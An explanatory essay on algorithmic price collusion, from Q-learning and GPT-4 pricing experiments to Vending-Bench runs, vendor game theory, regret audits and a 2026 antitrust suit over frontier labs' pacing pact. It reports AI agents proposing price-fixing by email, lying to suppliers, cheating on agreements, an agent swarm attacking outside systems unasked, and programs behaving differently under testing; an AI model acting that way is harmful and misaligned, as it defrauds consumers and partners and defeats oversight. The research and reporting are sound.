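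The results also depend on how the designer sets up the learning. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes research in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude, and adds that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that programs that learn only from the prices they charge can keep prices close to the level that maximizes joint profit, but that prices were competitive when the programs also calculated what every other price would have earned.

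Calvano and his co-authors argue in a reply, *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, that the disagreement comes from how the algorithms explore, and that programs that explore at random do learn to collude. Both groups may be right about the programs they studied, but firms are likely to choose settings with profit in mind. A vendor that compares settings by how much its clients earn will tend to keep the ones that lead to high prices.

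High prices can also come from programs that have learned badly. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learning sellers restricted their output, which raised prices. But programs with no memory and no concern for the future restricted it even more, though they could not punish a rival and had no reason to fear punishment. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, cite two later papers with similar doubts. Abada and Lambin traced apparent collusion to imperfect exploration, while den Boer and colleagues thought Calvano's simulations did not show that such programs systematically learn to collude.

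Calvano and colleagues had found that, in about half of the sessions in their main setting, each program's final strategy was the best response to the other's. On average, a better strategy would have earned a program only about 0.2 percent more. Together with the punishments, this makes bad learning an unlikely explanation for the main result. Bad learning better explains the high prices in one of their variations, in which a seller entered and left the market at random. In that variation, both programs had found their best strategy in fewer than 10 percent of sessions, and price cuts were often profitable, yet prices stayed well above the competitive level.

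*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes agents that remember too little to threaten rivals but still reach supracompetitive prices when they explore too little. Buyers pay the same high price whether or not threats sustain it. *Learning to Charge More* points out that an authority that looks only for punishment will miss such cases.

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that uses a pricing program's records to estimate whether the program could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, given what its rivals charged. The audit does not depend on finding punishment. In the earlier two-seller market, if both sellers charge 1, each fails because it could have earned more by charging 0.75. A seller at the competitive price passes.

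The audit's designers acknowledge that a colluding seller can pass by acting as though its costs were higher than they are. The auditor does not know the seller's costs, and charging 1 would be the right response to a rival's price of 1 if each unit cost 0.5 to make. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could instead obtain a pricing program and test it in a simulated market. But a program may behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's emissions software did.

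### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is harder to get because firms rarely disclose what software they use to set prices. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany but had no list of which ones had adopted pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced, such as more frequent price changes and quicker responses to rivals.

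Adoption raised margins only in markets with more than one station. If the software had simply been better at judging how much drivers would pay, stations without local rivals should have gained too. In markets with two stations, margins did not rise when only one adopted the software, but prices rose substantially after both did. This is what we would expect if the programs had learned not to undercut each other, since one program cannot do that alone.

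The study is the best field evidence for learned collusion, but its method does not identify which vendor supplied a station's software. A change in pricing behaviour may show only that the station adopted some. If two neighbouring stations bought from the same vendor, the vendor may have acted as a hub, and the higher margins would be evidence about shared software as much as about independent learning. The stations' programs also cannot have learned from live prices as slowly as Calvano's did, because the study covered far less than 97 years.

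### Language models with a price to set

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not need this long training in a particular market because their developers have already trained them on huge amounts of text. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues used. In every period, each agent received its unit cost, a price ceiling, the last 100 periods of both sellers' prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. It did not receive the demand formula, and nobody told it that its competitor was a computer. Each run lasted only 300 periods.

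The researchers compared two sets of instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. The first also told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units.

Both sets of instructions led to supracompetitive prices in 21 runs each. Under the first set, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to the joint maximum. Under the second, the average price was about 1.69 and the profit-gain index was about 0.55. A shopkeeper could choose either wording without thinking about competition. Asking the model about collusion would not help much either, because GPT-4 answered that it would not help sellers collude.

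Fish and colleagues also told the agents to prefer early profits to later ones. Impatience should make collusion harder, but the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

To find out why the agents did not undercut each other, the researchers examined the plans the agents wrote in the main experiment. Of the 88,419 sentences in those plans, only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one.

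They then tested whether such sentences affected prices. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. The new prices averaged 0.039 higher than the originals. With sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. The notes therefore influenced the agents' choices. But 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive price and the joint-maximum price, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of the result.

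The agents retaliated only mildly. Under the first set of instructions, when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other's next price was only about 0.01 lower on average. In the earlier two-seller market, a seller maximizing only its current profit would have lowered its price by a quarter of the cut. Undercutting was also profitable. When the researchers gave the two agents different instructions, the one with the second set charged less and earned more. The prospect of a price war seems to have helped keep the agents from cutting prices, even though their rival was unlikely to start a serious one. A determined competitor would find such prices easier to break than the ones in Calvano's experiment.

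In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions. Average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 at the joint maximum, which gives an index of 0.43. The result held but was weaker than with GPT-4, which had come close to the maximum with the same instructions. The researchers have also found the tendency, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google.

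Language models have shown similar behaviour in other simulated markets. In Fish and colleagues' auctions, agents reminded that lower bids mean lower payments made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of each product to sell divided the products between them.

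### Vending machines with email

Fish and colleagues' agents could communicate only through their prices. When researchers give agents a way to talk, some explicitly propose fixing prices. In one simulated auction with a chat channel, described in the forum post *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote: "Plan: each of us asks $102 this round to lift clearing price."

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in simulated businesses, lets its agents email each other. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and try to earn as much as they can. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 emailed its rivals to propose charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, as Inc. reported. Later models varied a good deal, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and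 Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| Model | Simulation | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Other business simulations | 4 of 12 runs |
| Claude Fable 5 | Other business simulations | 9 of 12 runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Arena | All 6 games |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | Arena | None in 4 games |

These agreements did not always hold. The Ukrainian report *Claude Opus 5 Became "Ruthless" Running a Vending Machine* (Syzov, 2026) describes a July 2026 competition among Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out within days. Once the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, and Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus then matched the price.

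Matching a price cut was a weak punishment. Suppose the three machines had been sharing their customers equally, and Sol then won all the customers by cutting its price by one cent. For every three bottles sold across the machines, Sol's profit would rise from $0.65 to $1.92. After its rivals matched the cut, Sol would earn one cent less per bottle than before. It would then take 127 days to lose what it had gained in one, and the stock was supposed to sell out within days. Only a much deeper price cut by its rivals would have made cheating unprofitable.

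Sol then complained to the simulation's "management" about Opus's price and asked for a penalty. Toy makers had made similar complaints to Toys "R" Us, which kept their boycott together. But management only ever replied that it had received the report and might act on it, and it never intervened.

The September results are encouraging, since Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But four games are a small sample, and all three models still lied to suppliers. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* also suggests that the older model avoided misconduct mainly because of the possible consequences. In one note, it described collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". A model that refuses for that reason might collude in a real business if it expected nobody to check.

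### How much a hub could add

No intermediary recommended prices to the Q-learning programs or Fish's agents, or gave them a rival's private data. So sellers in simple markets can keep prices high without an agreement or a hub. These experiments did not compare the same sellers with and without a hub, so they do not measure how much a hub would raise prices further.

A hub could not add much in Calvano's main two-seller market, because the index was already 0.85. It would have more room to help where separate agents do worse, such as with four sellers, when the index was 0.56, or just after programs met new partners, when the index was only about 0.20. A hub could give newcomers a price to aim for, so they would not have to learn each rival's habits from scratch.

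Dorner concluded in 2021 that it was too early to change antitrust law for self-learning agents, but that centralised pricing algorithms used by several competitors might already justify legislation. He doubted that learning agents could collude in complex markets, partly because research on cooperation between AI systems had found that agents have trouble understanding each other, communicating and making commitments, and lack institutions to keep them in line. Language models can now communicate well enough to propose a cartel by email. Commitment is still difficult, as Sol's one-cent price cut showed, and this is where a common intermediary that monitored prices and acted on complaints could help most.

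## One vendor, one model or one mediator serving several sellers

A vendor that sells pricing software to competitors wants to sell more software at a higher fee. That goal differs from maximizing one client's profit, or maximizing all the clients' combined profit as a cartel would. Economists have worked out what prices such a vendor would choose. Under some strong assumptions, those prices are less alarming than many competition authorities expected.

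### What a vendor gains from high prices

*The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (Harrington, 2022) models a single vendor that offers its pricing software to two competing sellers. Demand varies, and only the software can adjust prices in response, so a seller without the software must charge a constant price. The vendor announces a flat fee and how its software will set prices. Each seller then decides independently whether to buy, and a seller that buys cannot alter the prices the software sets. Harrington rules out the two easiest routes to a cartel by assuming that the fee cannot depend on the clients' profits and that the software cannot behave differently when a rival has bought it too.

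We can apply his formulas to the two-seller market. Suppose the 1 in each seller's demand formula becomes 1.2 in busy periods and 0.8 in slow ones, and that busy and slow periods are equally common. Profits are before the vendor's fee.

| How both sellers set prices | Slow price | Busy price | Average price | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed price | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.444 |
| Software each seller designs for itself | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.462 |
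| The vendor's software | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.464 |
| Prices that maximise joint profit | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.520 |

The vendor could program the prices in the last row, but it would struggle to sell the software. If one seller used it, the other could refuse it, charge a fixed 0.75 and earn 0.563, which is more than the 0.520 it would earn by joining. With the vendor's actual design, a seller that refuses earns only 0.444, which is 0.020 less than it would earn by joining, so the vendor can charge each seller up to 0.020. A higher average price would help the sellers that buy the software, but it would help a seller that refuses even more.

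Larger price swings don't have this drawback, because a seller without the software cannot exploit them. The vendor therefore makes prices respond to demand as strongly as a monopolist's would, but keeps the average price at the competitive level. Customers buy the same amount on average, but less of it when they want it most. As a result, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay is, in this example, just under 2 percent smaller than if each seller had designed its own software.

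When demand hardly varies, the vendor can raise the average price without any agreement. It does best by selling to only one of the two sellers. That seller commits to a price of about 0.71, and its rival, seeing this, raises its price to about 0.68. Both earn more than they did at 0.67, and the rival gains more. If the vendor can set a separate fee for each market, it switches to serving both sellers once demand typically varies by more than about 5 percent.

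Real clients can usually override a recommendation. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) models clients who have that option and a vendor that can cut off any client that uses it. The average price stays at the competitive level. The vendor needs the threat of cutting clients off because they are tempted to charge less than the software recommends when demand is strong, and more when it is weak.

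A vendor may therefore discourage overrides without running a cartel. Cendyn's scoring of hotels on their overrides would fit this model if Cendyn discouraged price rises in slow weeks as much as cuts in busy ones. The model does not as easily explain a vendor that resists only price cuts, as RealPage allegedly did with its one-sided guardrail.

The models assume that sellers understand what the software does and can easily do without it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), an experiment in which people chose whether to use a pricing algorithm, provides some support for this. Adoption rates ranged from 45 to 86 percent and fell as participants gained experience, and there was only limited evidence that the algorithm helped them collude. But the flat fee matters a great deal, because a vendor that took a share of its clients' profits would have a reason to program the last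 row of the table. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington accepts that a vendor may even have an incentive to recommend supracompetitive prices without its clients' knowledge.

### A test for joint adoption

If a vendor's independent clients get competitive average prices and a cartel's members do not, prices might reveal which kind of client the vendor has. *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement* (Harrington, 2024) turns this idea into a test. Its model has many sellers, some of which use the vendor's software. They adopt it independently in one version and by agreement in the other, where the vendor knows of the agreement and maximises their joint profit.

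With the demand figures from the two-seller market, the average prices are:

| Share of sellers using the software | Users, independent adoption | Users, agreed adoption | Non-users, agreed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 0.67 | 1.00 | – |

Sellers outside a cartel can undercut it, so a cartel can charge more as it covers more of the market. Harrington therefore recommends checking whether the average price among sellers that use the software rises with the share of sellers using it. Comparing users' prices with non-users' is less reliable, because users may have lower costs.

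The test requires data on who adopted the software, what they charged, and anything else that affects prices, such as costs. The share of sellers using the software must also vary, over time or between cities. This rules out markets with only two sellers, since an agreement between them means both use the software. The data must also cover a normal mix of busy and slow periods. The software makes prices swing more as more sellers adopt it, so data from busy periods alone would show prices rising with adoption even without an agreement.

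One advantage of the test is that an outsider can sometimes run it with public data before suing, while the vendor's code is still secret. Harrington points to the study of German petrol stations, which found that stations using pricing software charged more when more stations had adopted it. Calder-Wang and Kim found a similar pattern in rents.

But a positive result is better evidence of harm than of an agreement. Separate programs that learn not to undercut each other would produce the same pattern, and so would a shared program that misjudges demand because its clients' past prices moved together. Harrington's model includes neither possibility. It also assumes the vendor designs its software to maximize its fee, which a vendor may fail to do. A negative result is more informative, provided adoption varied enough that a cartel's prices would have changed. Harrington disclosed that a defendant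 in litigation over hotel software had retained him after he began the study.

Courts have treated competitors' willingness to give a vendor their private data as a sign that they expected the same from each other. *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel* (Harrington, 2026) also disputes this inference, arguing that a firm may want the vendor's skill whatever its competitors do, and that it can't work out their data from the prices it receives. This explains well why a hotel would hand over its own bookings, but less well why it would let the vendor use them to advise a competing hotel.

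Harrington thinks a data company makes an unusually effective hub if its clients agree to collude. The company sees the prices they actually charge in the course of its normal work, and it can punish a client that cheats by withdrawing the software. This threat is stronger when the software is better, because a client that leaves the cartel also loses the software. The usefulness that vendors cite in their defence can therefore support a larger markup.

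### How private recommendations change a game

A mediator, in game theory, is a party that receives private reports from the players and gives each a private recommendation. It doesn't have to set anyone's price. Suppose two shops must each decide whether to hold their price or run a sale this week. Their profits, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Shop B holds | Shop B runs a sale |
|---|---|---|
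| **Shop A holds** | A 6, B 6 | A 2, B 7 |
| **Shop A runs a sale** | A 7, B 2 | A 0, B 0 |

Both would like to earn 6, but either will run a sale if it expects the other to hold. Without help, one stable outcome is for one shop to run a sale while the other holds, which gives them an average of 4.5. Another is for each to hold with probability two thirds, which gives each an average of about 4.67, but sometimes both run sales and earn nothing.

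Now a mediator picks one of three plans at random: both hold, only A runs a sale, or only B does. It tells each shop only what that shop should do. A shop told to run a sale knows that the other is holding, so it obeys and earns 7 instead of 6. A shop told to hold knows only that the other is equally likely to be holding or running a sale. Obeying earns it 4 on average, and running a sale would earn 3.5. Both shops therefore follow the advice, and each earns 5 on average.

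This is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The mediator draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player its part, and no player can gain by departing from that recommendation. It works here only because the recommendations are private, since a shop told to hold would run a sale if it learned that the other was holding too.

In a communication equilibrium, the players first tell the mediator something only they know, such as whether they have too much stock. The mediator bases its advice on these reports. Each player must find it worthwhile both to report honestly and to follow the advice. If the mediator simply gave the sale to whichever shop claimed to have too much stock, both shops would claim it. The mediator would therefore have to deter false claims, perhaps by giving fewer later turns to a shop that claims often.

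A mediator's recommendations alone cannot raise prices in every market. If the sellers in the original two-seller market compete only once, each will charge 2/3 regardless of what a mediator recommends, because at any other pair of prices at least one seller would gain by changing its price. For them to charge more, either the mediator must be able to penalize sellers who ignore its recommendations, or the sellers must compete repeatedly so that they can punish each other.

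*Mediated Collusion* (2024), by Juan Ortner, Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky, studies intermediaries that recommend bids and can penalise firms that disobey. A simple example shows why such an intermediary would keep secrets. Two firms bid in an auction for a job that costs them nothing to do. The lowest bid wins, and the buyer will pay at most $100. The intermediary tosses a coin to decide which firm should win, tells the other to stay out, and can fine either firm $50 for disobeying.

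If the designated loser knows the winning bid, it can undercut it by a cent, so a $50 fine deters cheating only if the winning bid is $50 or less. Suppose instead that the intermediary secretly tells the winner to bid either $50 or $100, with equal probability. The loser can bid just under $100 and win half the time, or bid just under $50 and always win. Either way it expects to earn just under $50, which is less than the fine. The winner can't profit by disobeying either, because raising a $50 bid to $100 gains it only $50. Hiding the winning bid from the loser therefore raises the buyer's average price from at most $50 to $75, with no change in the fine.

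*The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, by Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, studies a real bidding ring that did something similar. When the ring feared defection, it kept the winning bid secret from the designated losers, so a loser that tried to cheat risked breaking with the ring and still losing the auction.

### Why less disclosure can help a cartel

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, observed that several cartels had kept their members' actions and results private, contrary to the usual view that members need to know a lot about each other so that nobody can cheat unnoticed. They showed that better information can undermine collusion by helping a firm find a more profitable way to cheat, and gave conditions under which a cartel that divides up the market does best by keeping its members' information private.

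Suppose two firms have each agreed to stay in their own territory. Selling in the other's territory would earn a firm $10 million in a good month and $2 million in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. It would also end the cartel, whose future is worth $8 million to the firm. A firm that knows conditions in its rival's territory will wait for a good month and enter, while one that doesn't know expects to gain only $6 million and so stays out.

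This weakens a common defence in price-fixing cases. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms tend to argue they cannot have been colluding because they "weren't sharing so much information".

A pricing vendor can choose how much to tell sellers about demand. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that sees demand when the sellers do not, and discloses whatever maximises their joint profit. In the basic model, the intermediary does this by reporting demand accurately when it is low and otherwise saying only that it is above a certain level. The recommended price is therefore the same throughout the high range.

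Take two sellers of identical products with no costs, who serve 2 − price units in a boom and 1 − price in a slump, each equally likely. A seller that undercuts takes the whole market for one period, after which both earn nothing. If δ, the weight on the next period's profit, is 0.55, the results are:

| | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Average joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers know demand | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
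| Sellers do not know demand | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Sellers that can see a boom are strongly tempted to undercut, so the cartel survives only if it keeps the boom price low. When they can't tell a boom from a slump, the temptation is always moderate, and they can charge 0.75 throughout. Customers then pay more in both booms and slumps. In a slump, they pay more than a monopolist would charge if it knew demand.

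The benefit of hiding demand depends on demand rising and falling for all sellers at once. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that Harrington and Ortner found full disclosure to be best in a related model where local changes in demand cancel out across the market. It is also uncertain how well the model fits real vendors. Sugaya and Wolitzky think the limited evidence on RealPage is consistent with prices that fall readily in downturns and rise less readily in upturns. But Calder-Wang and Kim found that landlords using pricing software raised rents more in booms than other landlords did, which is harder to reconcile with that pattern.

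These results are consistent with the detection-lag formula, in which faster detection always helps a cartel. Knowing what a rival did yesterday makes cheating easier to punish, but a firm that knows today's demand can more easily choose a good moment to cheat. A shared intermediary can monitor everything and tell its clients only when someone has cheated. A rule that only limits what a vendor shows its clients could therefore leave a cartel intact, or even help it. The RealPage settlement is better in this respect because it also limits the data that the software may use.

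### Sellers that use the same language model

Competitors that do not share a pricing vendor may still ask the same pretrained language model what to charge. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested whether using different models reduces collusion, with agents running on models from several developers. Mixing the models did not in itself reduce collusion, because the tendency to keep prices high was a trait of the individual model and did not depend on whether its competitors used the same one.

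Mixing models did affect which ones profited. DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, the reverse of their ranking by tendency to raise prices. The models that pushed prices up benefited their rivals, much as the lone client does in Harrington's low-variation market.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that pairing a large model with a smaller one did little to deter collusion. The pairing could even help collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

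An instruction to avoid collusion had much more effect. It lowered the average price charged by agents with unequal amounts of data from 2.09 to 1.44, or from 42 percent above to 2 percent below a baseline of about 1.47. That baseline matches the competitive price in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. Two patient agents with the instruction charged only 1.04, 29 percent below the baseline, which would leave them almost no profit if each unit costs 1, as in Calvano's market. The result shows that instructions can change the agents' prices, but it is less useful as a practical remedy because a business would not keep such an instruction for long.

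*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may need to look at agents' instructions and written reasoning, as well as their code and prices. If sellers share a model, its developer could correct a collusive tendency for all of them at once, but could also strengthen one with a single update.

Retraining on clients' pooled results could do this without anyone intending it. Suppose both sellers in the original two-seller market use one model and charge the competitive price of 0.667. If the developer tests a price of 0.75 with one seller, that seller's profit falls from 0.444 to 0.438, and the developer rejects the change. If it tests 0.75 with both, each seller's profit rises to 0.469, and the developer keeps the change. Repeated tests with both sellers will lead to the collusive price of 1. The developer would be improving its product for its clients,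 and may believe it is doing nothing more. We don't know how strongly real models would respond to such retraining, but a regulator could ask whether a developer evaluates changes one seller at a time or across whole markets.

### Auditing prices without reading the code

Hartline and colleagues propose an audit that checks whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices. It measures regret, the extra profit per period that the best replacement prices would have brought, and requires neither the source code nor any knowledge of the rivals' intentions. In the original two-seller market, each seller's regret is 0.0625 if both charge 1, and zero if both charge 2/3. In the market with busy and slow periods, a seller using the vendor's software has a regret of only 0.0025. An audit strict enough to flag regret this small could catch a harm that Harrington's adoption test misses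 because the average price never changes, but a more lenient audit would miss it too.

The audit checks each price separately because a simpler test, which looks only for a better single price to charge all customers, can easily miss profitable price changes. In an example from Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognise customers who will not pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival always charges 0.66. No single price would earn the first seller more, so the simpler test would clear it. The full audit detects that the seller would earn more by lowering its 0.66 price to 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price.

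The auditor cannot observe what a seller would have earned at a price it did not charge, so the program must occasionally try other prices at random and record how likely it was to choose each one. The auditor uses those trials to estimate the profits it could not observe, giving more weight to prices the program rarely tried. Hartline and colleagues define the amount of data needed as the number of periods after which a seller with low regret will very probably pass and one with at least twice the permitted regret will very probably fail.

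That number depends heavily on how often the program experiments. Suppose one customer arrives each hour, and the audit has to detect a regret of 0.0625 in a seller that charges 1. The audit would need roughly 100 trials of the price 0.75 to distinguish the lost profit from chance. That would take about 14 months if the program tries 0.75 in one hour out of a hundred, and about six weeks if it does so in one hour out of ten. More customers per hour would shorten both times. A seller that has experimented too little may fail the audit even if it has done nothing wrong.

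A colluding seller can make its prices look competitive by overstating its costs. To limit this, the auditor sets a range of plausible costs and judges the seller's prices at whichever cost in that range makes them look best. If the upper limit is 0.2 per unit, a seller that has no costs and charges 1, as its rival does, still has a regret of 0.0225, so a sufficiently strict audit will catch it. Hartline and colleagues suggest a tougher rule for platforms that recommend prices and already record their clients' costs. Under this rule, the prices would have to be competitive at the recorded costs. The same rule would suit many shared pricing vendors. A seller can also pass the audit by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

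The audit also allows competitors' prices to move together, since every hotel in a business district should charge more on weekdays. Sellers in a correlated equilibrium, where each responds as well as it can to what it knows, would therefore pass. They include the two shops that earned 5 by following a mediator's private advice.

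## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the antitrust suit against four labs

An auditor with the right records can estimate whether a seller would have earned more at a different price, but nobody has a comparable way to estimate how fast a company ought to improve its product. This makes it hard to tell whether rivals that slow down together are being cautious or colluding. That question reached a US court in September 2026, after the heads of four leading AI companies publicly discussed slowing the development of frontier AI (the most capable models). No shared system was setting the companies' pace, but the proposals relied on outside evaluators to check what each company was doing, and an evaluator's legal position depends largely on whether the agreement it checks is lawful.

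### From a conditional promise to a lawsuit

In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's main commitment, which is that Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

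The essay made the promise conditional because a company that paused alone would only change which company led. Pausing alone might even leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up. A useful pause would need several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Felstead recalls that none of this was in place in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every lab to stop training its largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused.

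In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

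Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

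His plan had three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

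Amodei did not propose to stop training models, and wrote that progress would still seem fast. He acknowledged that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support. He suggested that the government did not have to join the companies' discussions but would have to issue a narrow antitrust waiver, an official assurance that certain safety conversations would not expose the companies to liability.

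OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably the same day. Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued all four companies in the federal court for the Northern District of California.

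### Offer and acceptance in public

The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* took their evidence that competitors communicated from the news, while most price-fixing plaintiffs have to search for it. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes. It describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance.

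The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent everyone in the country who does. They allege that the companies restricted output by agreeing to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, which leaves subscribers with less for their money. The plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages, which are three times whatever loss they can prove. Because they allege a direct agreement among competitors, they do not have to piece one together from separate contracts with a shared intermediary, as renters and hotel guests did.

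The plaintiffs also emphasize the waiver. Amodei wrote that certain conversations would need one, but none existed, and Altman declined to wait. The complaint presents the request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

The plaintiffs do not allege in their complaint that the companies' fears about safety are fake. They also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to the companies setting the rules themselves. He argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements among profit-seeking companies control its safety.

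The companies did not immediately comment on the suit. News outlets had reported no defence brief or ruling by early December, so the arguments against the complaint have to come from the facts and older cases.

### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

The alleged agreement has few specific terms. Interstate named the minimum ticket price it wanted in its letter to the film distributors, and the airlines' fare filings specified a fare and a date. Amodei's essay, by contrast, proposed limits on the rate of progress but did not specify a rate, a starting date or a list of models. Altman's reply is also ambiguous. He welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and wanted to "begin the work of providing this confidence", which could mean letting evaluators in without slowing anything down. Four companies can agree that a problem exists, and even that slower progress would be good, without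 committing to do anything about it.

Competitors can still reach an agreement through public statements, as the government alleged the airlines did. But government officials and the public also read an essay about the risks of AI, unlike a fare that nobody can yet buy, and the essay's author asked governments to act. If a court treated every such essay as an offer to collude, it would be risky for executives to discuss the dangers of their industry's product.

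Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms direct contact between competitors. But work that had been going on for several weeks must have begun before 12 September, so it fits poorly with an agreement that rivals proposed and accepted on that day. The work also left out SpaceXAI, and the evidence against that company seems to be little more than Musk's public support. The plaintiffs would need to find out what the other three had been working on, because sharing methods for testing models would be far easier to defend than comparing release schedules.

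The request for a waiver proves less than the complaint suggests. Careful companies ask for legal assurance even about conduct they believe is lawful, because lawsuits are expensive even to win. If courts treated such requests as confessions, companies would stop making them. Altman's decision to go ahead would be more damaging if he had meant the conversations for which Amodei wanted a waiver, but his post does not establish that he did.

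The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if the four companies visibly slowed down, because conduct that would have hurt each firm acting alone is one of the plus factors that suggest a conspiracy. Anthropic wrote that a company pausing alone would lose its lead, and the July statement described intense pressure on every company not to slow down unilaterally. Both would be strong evidence that the companies had not each decided independently to slow down.

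There was little sign of a slowdown in September, so harm will be difficult to prove. The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared. OpenAI announced a large set of new products on 29 September (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). To win damages, a subscriber would have to show that the agreement delayed some improvement, and how much that improvement was worth. If an upgrade worth $5 a month came two months late, the loss would be $10, or $30 after trebling. Across millions of subscribers that is a large sum, but nobody outside the companies knows when the upgrade would otherwise have been ready. An injunction requires only a threatened loss, so the plaintiffs have a better chance of getting one if they can prove an agreement.

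### Safety as a defence

Suppose they can. The companies would want to argue that they had slowed down for everyone's safety, but American precedent is against that defense.

The main case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing for work on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for buyers, so competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that their industry was an exception.

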